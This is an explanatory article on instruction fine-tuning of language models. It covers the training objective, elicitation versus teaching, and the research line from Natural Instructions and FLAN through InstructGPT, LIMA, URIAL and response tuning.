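# Instruction fine-tuning: drawing out and steering what language models do by training on examples

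## What instruction fine-tuning is

Instruction fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, trains a language model to carry out requests. It starts from a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next piece of text, and trains it further on examples that each pair an instruction with a good response. It is one kind of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general term for training a model to reproduce given target outputs. Developers of chat assistants nearly always begin with it and then use other methods.

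The effect is easiest to see when two models get the same prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, Lambert (2025) used the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". He gave it to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, and to Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the Meta model further. The base model wrote George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and John McCain, an executive order, and a deadline in a gambling law, followed by scraps of what looks like web-page metadata. Tülu wrote two sentences that named Bush as president and gave the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

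Both outputs contain the right answer, so the further training can't have supplied it. But a base model can also fail to do what it is asked. In January 2022 the company OpenAI published *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, in which its base model, GPT-3, is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests, beginning "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The tuned version, InstructGPT, began its explanation with "People went to the moon". GPT-3's list alone doesn't show whether the model could have explained the landing.

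Tülu and InstructGPT both went through later stages of training, so these comparisons overstate what instruction fine-tuning does alone. An exercise in Lambert's book isolates its effect. The reader trains a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a set of human-written instructions and responses, and prints its output on a fixed list of prompts every 50 steps. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at the start, but after a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops.

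### Why a base model continues instead of answering

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model continuing "So long and thanks for" by giving 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other tokens. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

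Pretraining repeats this prediction exercise over an enormous body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Each wrong or low-confidence prediction slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. Predicting well requires a good deal of knowledge. A model can't reliably complete "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" without some record of Virginia Woolf.

A base model does sometimes continue a question with an answer, because many web pages have answers below questions. The web also has many quizzes and worksheets, where one question follows another. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. GPT-3's list of things to explain to a child was the same sort of continuation, and it was not a mistake by the standard of pretraining.

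### The training objective

Instruction fine-tuning keeps the prediction exercise and changes the text. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives the usual formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th instruction in the dataset, yᵢ is its response, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response given the instruction. The sum runs over all examples. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss would be zero only if the model gave every response a probability of one.

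A model doesn't return a probability for a whole response. It returns one for each token, given everything before it, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss on a response is the sum of the losses on its tokens. In the standard version, a loss mask excludes the instruction's tokens from this sum, so they serve only as context. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) divides the same objective by the total number of response tokens, which turns it into an average. For a fixed dataset that number is constant, so dividing by it doesn't change which weights are best.

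In the second formula, the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ come from the response in the dataset, so training scores each token as though the model had written the reference response up to that point. If the model would have opened differently, training does not cover how it would have continued from that opening.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model responded to "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." instead of a translation. Suppose the dataset pairs this request with "Le petit chien", and each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented, and the losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms.

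| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| petit | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| chien | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Whole response | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

Training has cut the loss from 4.61 nats to 1.61. The least likely token, "chien", accounted for half of the original loss and also gets the strongest correction. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. The upward push therefore starts at 0.9 for "chien" and 0.5 for "Le".

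The loss can also be read as the length of the message needed to send someone the response, if sender and receiver share the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation throughout. The better the model predicts the response, the shorter the message, which here shrinks from 6.6 bits to 2.3.

A program that samples from the model used to produce "Le petit chien" one time in a hundred and now produces it one time in five. This increase does not show that the model has learned any French. "Chien" may have had a probability of only 0.1 because nothing in the weights connected it with "dog". Or the connection may already have been there, and the model put most of the probability on "prince", which follows "Le petit" in the title of a very famous book. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases. One example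 also does not show whether the model can now translate "the small cat" or has only memorised three words.

A high loss doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, either. A model that tends to begin with "In French, that would be" might translate perfectly and still give the three-word response alone a low probability. Training on such an example partly teaches it to leave out the preamble.

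### Elicitation, teaching and steering

Researchers call the two explanations of "chien" elicitation and teaching. Elicitation makes a model show an ability it already has but does not display by default. Teaching gives it an ability or knowledge that it lacked.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* describes an example of elicitation. When asked for tiramisu, a model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics usually gave a normal-looking recipe. Mathematics problems contain no instructions for making desserts, so whatever the model needed to write a recipe must have come from pretraining.

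If a manufacturer assigns random nine-digit codes to its spare parts after a model's pretraining has ended, no prompt can draw the codes out of the model, because it doesn't contain them. Fine-tuning on a list of parts and codes could teach them to the model.

Steering changes which of its possible behaviours a model tends to show. A model that can list ways to embezzle money can usually also write a refusal, and training on examples can change which it is more likely to write. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, describe how Bianchi and colleagues collected harmful questions, had a language model paraphrase them and write safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. Adding as few as 500 of these examples to a large instruction dataset made the resulting models substantially less harmful. This result is about what the models tended to write, and they might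 still have been able to produce harmful answers if someone had tried harder to get them.

The distinction between elicitation and teaching matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a model already has a dangerous ability, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out, whereas an ability that has to be taught is harder to obtain. They also explain that the two cases are hard to tell apart, because models with a hidden ability and models without it can get identical scores before tuning, and the loss can fall in both cases once tuning begins.

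In 2022, OpenAI suggested that its training procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. A related but stronger view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that tuning mostly selects a style and format. OpenAI's reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Such a small amount of training is a fair reason to doubt that tuning taught GPT-3 much, but it can't show whether any particular ability was new. A list of spare parts would fit into a tiny fraction of that 2%, and a model tuned on it would still have learned something new.

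*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can do more than elicit existing behaviour, because good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. It also argues that the later, reward-based stages may only amplify behaviour already within the model's reach if they keep the model close to its starting point.

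### How it differs from single-task fine-tuning and from prompting

Before instruction fine-tuning, fine-tuning usually meant adapting a model to one task. To classify film reviews, for example, an engineer would add a small output layer to a pretrained model and train it on reviews labelled positive or negative. The resulting model could only classify reviews. Instruction fine-tuning needs no new output layer because it presents every task as text. A single dataset may include requests for the sentiment of a sentence, the English translation of "No tenía lavandería" and the name of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and the model generates each answer as ordinary tokens.

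Instruction fine-tuning also has a different aim. Developers hope the model will follow kinds of instructions that appear nowhere in its training data, and early projects such as Google's FLAN set out to test this. The standard test therefore keeps whole families of tasks out of training. Jurafsky and Martin note that one large collection contains 25 datasets on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Holding out one of them and training on the other 24 would show very little about how the model handles a new kind of task.

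Fine-tuning on a single-task dataset written out as text is mathematically the same as instruction fine-tuning, since both use the same loss function. The tiramisu result suggests that even a narrow dataset can bring out a general habit of following requests. The two differ in the breadth of their examples and in what the developer expects of the model afterwards.

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. A user can word a request so that an answer is the most likely continuation, for instance by ending it with "A:", or put a few worked examples before it. Including worked examples is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt without them is called zero-shot. Both approaches can work well on a base model, but the effect lasts only while the text stays in the context. Worked examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format. Jurafsky and Martin cite findings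 that even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects apply to every later conversation without taking up room in the prompt. It may also achieve more than the prompts people think to try. When OpenAI added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to put the model into an "instruction-following mode", the people comparing outputs still significantly preferred InstructGPT. But InstructGPT had also gone through the later training stages, and a better prefix might have narrowed the gap.

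### The stages that usually follow

Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Each example holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so unlike an example with a single reference response, it gives the model evidence about what to avoid as well as what to write. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, and can still be wrong. In one dataset that Jurafsky and Martin quote, the prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the chosen reply is false but better than the rejected reply, "Yes." Some methods first fit a separate reward model that predicts which response people would prefer. Others, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model on the pairs directly.

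Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own responses, scores them, and changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score may come from a reward model or an automatic checker. If the question is how much birdseed Herman needs for three months at one cup a day, the checker tests only whether the final answer is 90 cups. Because the model trains on its own responses, nobody has to write example answers. Tülu 3 followed the usual order of stages, with about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then RL on some ten thousand prompts, by Lambert's count. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a different order for its reasoning model R1. It ran a long stage of RL, filtered the resulting responses, went back to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of RL.

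## How the method developed, from cross-task generalisation to chat assistants

Researchers trained single models on many language tasks before anyone used the term "instruction tuning". In 2020, for instance, UnifiedQA put 20 question-answering datasets into one format. Researchers usually tested such models on new examples of a familiar task, or on a new dataset of a familiar kind. In 2021 several groups, not yet aiming to build chat assistants, set a harder test called cross-task generalisation. They checked whether a model could do a kind of task left out of its training if someone described the task in words.

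### Natural Instructions

Crowdworkers, people paid online to do small jobs, can usually do a new job after reading a page of instructions. Researchers had written many such pages to build their datasets. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, collected the instructions for nine datasets from the datasets' creators and split them into the smallest steps that made sense alone. QASC, a set of science questions, became several separate tasks, including combining two facts, writing a question, answering it and inventing a wrong answer. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 instances, each an input with its correct output.

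Every task description follows the same schema, with a title, a one-sentence prompt, a full definition, a list of things to avoid, points of emphasis, and examples of good and bad outputs. The examples explain why the output is good or bad, and the bad ones also suggest fixes. People who answered 240 instances using these descriptions got more than 96% right, so the descriptions contained enough information to do the tasks.

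The main experiment used BART-base, a model with only 140 million parameters (adjustable weights). Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned it on 49 "seen" tasks and tested it on 12 "unseen" ones, once with the full instructions attached to every input and once with the inputs alone. They scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order. The model scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them, a gain of 19 points that the paper reports as 19%. BART models trained directly on each test task averaged 66.

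Part of the gain is unsurprising, because a paragraph without instructions doesn't indicate whether the model should answer a question about it or write one. Varying the number of training tasks gave better evidence of generalisation. Scores on unseen tasks rose as the researchers added training tasks with instructions, but stayed flat without instructions. Instructions also helped when training left out the entire category of question writing, though the score on that category only rose from 6 to 17.

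Different parts of the schema helped with different tasks. Adding the definition to the one-sentence prompt raised the classification score from 7 to 50, while adding good examples raised the question-writing score from 27 to 53. Removing the bad examples from the full instructions raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44, which put GPT-3 ahead. This undercuts one of the paper's headline results, that the tuned BART beat a model more than a thousand times its size. The GPT-3 engine in this experiment was also called "davinci-instruct", so it may already have had some instruction training.

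### FLAN

Later in 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tried the idea on LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as BART-base. They named the tuned version FLAN and described it in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. The team sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment. For each dataset they wrote ten templates for turning raw examples into instructions. Up to three templates reversed the task, so that a dataset of labelled film reviews also produced requests to write a review.

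The researchers defined unseen tasks strictly. To test entailment, they removed every entailment dataset from training. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to judging whether one follows from the other. Since the excluded datasets depended on which cluster of tasks was being tested, they had to tune a separate model for each cluster.

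Instruction tuning took very little training compared with pretraining. FLAN trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. LaMDA-PT's pretraining corpus had 2.49 trillion, so instruction tuning added about one token for every 10,000. Wei and colleagues put the extra training at less than 2% of pretraining, but they counted steps rather than tokens.

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten it also beat GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. These counts use the template that did best on a separate development set, so a user's first wording of a request might do slightly worse. Because GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, comparing FLAN with its own base model is a better measure of the effect of tuning. The scores below, averaged over FLAN's templates, show how much the base model could already do.

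| Held-out task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA, %) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2, %) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Entailment (ANLI, first round, %) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. In the first three rows, a few worked examples brought the base model almost exactly to FLAN's level. The base model could evidently already translate French and answer trivia questions, and tuning removed the need to show it examples first, which looks like elicitation. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult entailment test where guessing gives 33%, worked examples didn't help at all, but tuning added eight points. FLAN may have learned something new about entailment from its other tasks, or the examples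 may have been a poor way to bring out what the base model could do.

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Most of these tests were written as sentences to complete. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible ending to a passage, FLAN scored 56.4 against the base model's 57.0. Pretraining already trains a model to finish passages, so an instruction to do so adds very little.

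### What FLAN's ablations found

Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or vary one ingredient to see how much it contributed. In the first, they held out three clusters of tasks (entailment, commonsense reasoning and answering questions from memory) and trained models on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. The researchers always added the clusters with the most tasks first, so the experiment can't show which clusters mattered most. They also found that using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results by almost 10%, but using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference. They had written ten to stop the model from fitting to one wording.

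Another ablation removed the instructions. One model trained on only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. A second model trained on the same kind of pairs, with a label before each input naming the task and dataset. Averaged over four held-out clusters, FLAN scored 55.2, the model with labels 46.6 and the model with only inputs and outputs 37.3.

The two altered models were tested with instructions despite never having trained on them, which could have lowered their scores. Wei and colleagues checked this for the model trained with labels by using labels in the test as well, and its score rose only to 47.0. The mismatch between training and test therefore explains very little of that model's deficit. The model trained on bare inputs had no such check, because without any instruction at test time it could not have known what to do.

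In the ablation on model size, tuning improved the two largest models (68 and 137 billion parameters) on held-out tasks but made the three smaller ones (422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion) worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general, but they did not test this explanation. If the result held for small models in general, instruction tuning would be useful only to organisations that could afford to run very large ones.

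### T0 and the dispute over small models

A month after FLAN, a large public collaboration published results that contradicted this. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) also used 62 datasets and 12 kinds of task, but its model, T0, had 11 billion parameters. The researchers held out four kinds of task at once, so that they could test a single model on all four. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. If anything, the comparison put T0 at a disadvantage, because it used T0's median score across many prompts but GPT-3's score on the single prompt its developers had reported.

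A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 also improved on held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the conflict with FLAN. The first was the underlying model. T0 was built from T5, which learned to fill in missing pieces of text before it learned to continue text. T5 also has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part processes the input and another writes the output, whereas LaMDA-PT is a decoder-only model like GPT-3. The second explanation was the prompts, written by 36 contributors who were encouraged to be inventive. In one prompt for detecting paraphrases, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions can be merged.

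Some evidence supports the second explanation. Increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets, whereas FLAN's extra templates had almost no effect. But Sanh and colleagues left the question to future work, and nobody tuned a small LaMDA model on T0's prompts to settle it.

T0's results on sentence completion were consistent with FLAN's. Its median accuracy on HellaSwag was 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction and gave the model only the passage, the median rose to 57.93%.

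### From dozens of tasks to more than a thousand

The first projects had all found that more training tasks helped, so the next ones collected far more. In April 2022, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the original 61 tasks to 1,616, with contributions from 88 people and material in 55 languages. The team used 757 of the tasks to tune Tk-Instruct, a set of English-language models built from T5, and tested the models on 119 others.

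Generalisation depended more on the variety of tasks than on the number of examples of each. Scores on the unseen tasks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, but adding examples stopped helping at about 64 per task. Across the 757 training tasks, that comes to fewer than 50,000 examples, a small fraction of the millions in the full collection.

A greater variety of training tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, scored 48.0 ROUGE-L after tuning on all 757 tasks, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on 128 of them. An untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2, barely better than the 28.5 achieved by copying the answer from one of the examples in the prompt.

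Average scores can hide the limits of this generalisation. Wang and colleagues trained some models only on task definitions and others only on worked examples. A model trained with two examples per task scored 49.3 when tested with two examples, but 22.4 when tested with a definition instead. T0 scored only 32.3 on the whole benchmark, and Wang and colleagues suspected that its training prompts were too different in style from their own. These models had learned to use a particular style of instruction, and users could easily write requests in a different one.

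In October 2022 Google combined most of these public datasets with new ones and used the result to tune its PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists 1,836 tasks for the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, and an average improvement of 9.4% across tasks. It also describes the main novelty in the training data, chain-of-thought examples, in which the steps of reasoning come before the answer. The 9.4% figure is a claim about Google's largest models, so it does not help settle the dispute over small ones.

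By this time it was hard to say which collection was best, because each team had tuned a different model. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) compared the collections directly by tuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with no examples in the prompt. The model tuned on Flan-PaLM's data scored 50.3. The model tuned on an expanded version of T0's data scored 46.1, the one tuned on the original FLAN data 41.4, and the one tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions 35.6. The top score was also slightly higher than the 49.1 of OPT-IML-Max, a tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Those two models differ in pretraining as well as tuning data, so that result can't be put down to the tuning data alone.

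Longpre and colleagues also tested which parts of the recipe mattered. Much of the advantage came from reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit a given answer, and without them the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Training on a mix of prompts with worked examples (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot) improved performance on both kinds, although the researchers had expected a trade-off, especially in a small model. Making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot noticeably raised zero-shot performance.

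They then tuned five sizes of T5 on random selections of between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. MMLU scores kept rising up to the full set for every size except the smallest, T5-Small. T5-Base, with about 220 million parameters, kept improving long after the 40 or so tasks that had supposedly used up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. Performance on the training tasks, however, peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, more so for smaller models. So limited capacity probably plays some role, but it can't be why FLAN's small models got worse at unseen tasks.

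These results mean that FLAN's finding was not a general rule about small models, but they don't explain it. T0, Tk-Instruct and the Flan Collection's test models all came from T5, so the architecture remained a possible cause until someone successfully tuned small decoder-only models.

### InstructGPT and real requests

Earlier projects had drawn mostly on datasets that researchers had built for their own purposes, which lean towards tasks with short answers that a program can mark. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a different mix of tasks when they sorted a large sample of OpenAI customers' prompts by use for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. A typical request was for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and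 befriends a seal.

Customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI first had contractors write both instructions and responses. It tuned an early version of InstructGPT on these examples and offered it on a public test page, where customers typed in their own requests. It then used those requests as training data for the next version. OpenAI warned customers of this, took at most 200 prompts from each, removed personal information from the training prompts and made sure no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

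The demonstration set was over 96% English and had about 13,000 training prompts, to which a team of about 40 contractors wrote responses. OpenAI trained the model on it for 16 passes. The loss on demonstrations outside the training set rose after the first pass, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving, an early sign that loss is a poor guide to a model's usefulness.

Training this supervised model was the first of three stages. OpenAI then trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and finally used that model for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. For the 175-billion-parameter version, the supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (days of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

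The supervised stage used only about 0.13% of the pretraining compute, but contractors preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a prefix meant to make it follow instructions. Two of the paper's authors had each spent an hour looking for the best wording for this prefix, and the one chosen was the one the reward model scored highest. After the later stages of training, contractors chose the full InstructGPT's outputs over the supervised model's about 73% of the time.

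Some of this advantage may come from using the same team of contractors to produce the training data and judge the results. OpenAI therefore also hired people who had produced none of the data, and their preferences were similar. The results were also much the same on prompts that customers had written for the ordinary GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested academic data by tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's collection and, separately, on about a million from T0's. Contractors rated both models about as highly as GPT-3 with the prefix. Against the model tuned on 13,000 demonstrations, the FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%, because the demonstrations resembled what customers asked for.

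On academic tasks, the result was reversed. InstructGPT scored 52.1 when Wang and colleagues ran it on their benchmark, while their own 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 62.0. Each team's model did better on the kind of request in its training data, so "better at following instructions" meant different things in the two papers. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

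InstructGPT also bears on the dispute over small models, because it shows that a small decoder-only model can benefit from learning to follow instructions. OpenAI trained decoder-only versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and reported that human demonstrations improved all three and reinforcement learning then improved them further. Contractors even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with both methods to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison used customers' requests rather than held-out academic tasks, so it doesn't repeat FLAN's experiment.

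InstructGPT also showed signs of generalising beyond its training data. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code, which was rare in its training set. OpenAI picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. The model sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. The examples all come from the full InstructGPT, so they don't show how much the demonstrations alone achieved.

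### From InstructGPT to the models of 2026

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it described as a sibling of InstructGPT. Most of the dates below for later recipes come from Lambert's (2026) talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

- **2022–2023:** Developers follow InstructGPT's order of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning. Self-Instruct and Alpaca use language models to write most of the training examples, and LIMA gets by with 1,000 carefully chosen ones.
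- **2023:** OpenAI's GPT-4 report popularises "post-training" as a name for everything that comes after pretraining.
- **2024:** Llama 3 and Tülu 3 belong to a generation of recipes with more stages, among them reinforcement learning with automatic checkers.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek-R1 makes large-scale reinforcement learning the central stage.
- **2026:** Following MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, several developers train specialist models from a shared supervised model and then distil them into one.

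## What the base model can already do before tuning

Tülu 3's recipe used about a million instruction examples, and InstructGPT's supervised stage used 13,000. A developer with a new base model may need far fewer, or none. To find out how few, several groups removed most of the examples, the instructions, or the training itself, and checked what still worked.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

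Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the later training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the model only has to learn to favour helpful answers over the other kinds of text it can already produce, so a small set of examples should be enough.

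The researchers took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a creative-writing forum on Reddit and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept the responses close to one style, that of a helpful assistant.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. These figures include ties, so LIMA beat GPT-4 in fewer than 43% of cases. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because both models started from the same base model. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, even though Alpaca had trained on 52,000 examples.

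In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a training set up to 16 times larger did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers. Removing the quality filters lowered the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was first trained only on single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added only 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

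LIMA's results show that a base model doesn't need tens of thousands of tuning examples before people like its answers, but they leave open how the 1,000 examples changed the model.

### Replacing the training with a prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method that works without changing the model's weights. It puts a description of a good assistant and three worked examples before every request, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers imitate ChatGPT's style by restating the question, giving details in a numbered list where that suits the question, and closing with a short summary. One answer responds to someone who wants to torture a friend for stealing money.

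The test had 1,000 instructions, 800 ordinary and 200 risky. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary ones for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the answers to the risky ones for safety. These are the average scores out of 5.

| Base model | Bare template | URIAL, three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
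| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples can't contain the knowledge needed for a thousand varied requests, so the base models must already have had it. Tuning therefore isn't necessary for this kind of request. Lin and colleagues wrote that it may still be necessary for coding and mathematics, where the open models in their study, including those prompted with URIAL, were weak.

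The wording of the prompt greatly affected the results. With plainer examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2 7B averaged only 3.18, so testing with that prompt alone would have badly underestimated the model.

Lin and colleagues also looked at where tuning changes a model's choices. They had Llama-2-chat write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. Llama-2-chat's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals.

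This evidence is weaker than it looks because the base model was continuing the tuned model's text at every step. The test therefore shows that it can continue a good answer, which is easier than starting one. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* compares this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the remaining moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

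### Training on responses alone

The same paper also describes response tuning, which removes the instructions and trains the model only on the responses, each placed after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers applied it to Llama-2-7B and to OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using LIMA's data. An automatic judge compared the models' answers with those of the same base models tuned on full instruction-response pairs. The response-tuned models won about 43% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

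A model can learn to follow instructions by training on responses alone, because the base model can already match responses to instructions about as well as a tuned one. The researchers checked whether a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version 77.4%. But the base model gives other kinds of text, such as a second question, a higher probability than any response. Training on responses makes all of them more likely, and the model already tends to favor the one that fits the instruction.

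In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) found much the same with four newer models and three datasets, this time using human raters. The raters judged 94% of untuned Llama-3.1-8B's answers unacceptable. After training on Alpaca's responses alone, the model gave acceptable answers 97% of the time, compared with 99% when the instructions were included. URIAL's prompt also worked about as well when An and colleagues deleted its questions and kept only the answers.

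These experiments show that tuning does not mainly teach the model to connect a request with its answer, though training on pairs does add something. On a benchmark that breaks each instruction into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of them untuned, 69% after training on responses alone and 77% after training on pairs. One instruction required keywords after each exam question, separated by semicolons. The model trained on responses alone put them before the questions and used commas.

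Smaller models depended more on the pairs. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 Alpaca responses, without showing the models any of the unsafe requests. Google's Gemma-2-9B then refused 88% of unsafe requests, close to the 92% it refused after training on pairs. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma refused 45%, compared with 90% after training on pairs.

One possible objection is that developers now often put instruction data into pretraining, so a "base" model has already had some instruction tuning. OLMo is a useful check because its developers did not deliberately include such data, yet its win rate was almost the same as Llama's. For a developer choosing a model today, instruction data in pretraining is a practical advantage, since newer base models may need even less tuning.

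### Training on one kind of task, or on none

Response tuning still shows the model what good answers look like in general. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* removes that too by training models on a single kind of task and testing them on ordinary requests. The table gives each model's win rate against the same base model tuned on LIMA's full pairs.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
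|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

After four of the five kinds of training, the models gave recognisable answers to unrelated questions, often with a trace of the training data. The recipe model, for example, began its account of how US states got their names with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients. The models trained on chess were the exception, answering nearly everything with a chess game. The researchers speculated that this may be because chess games open in so few ways.

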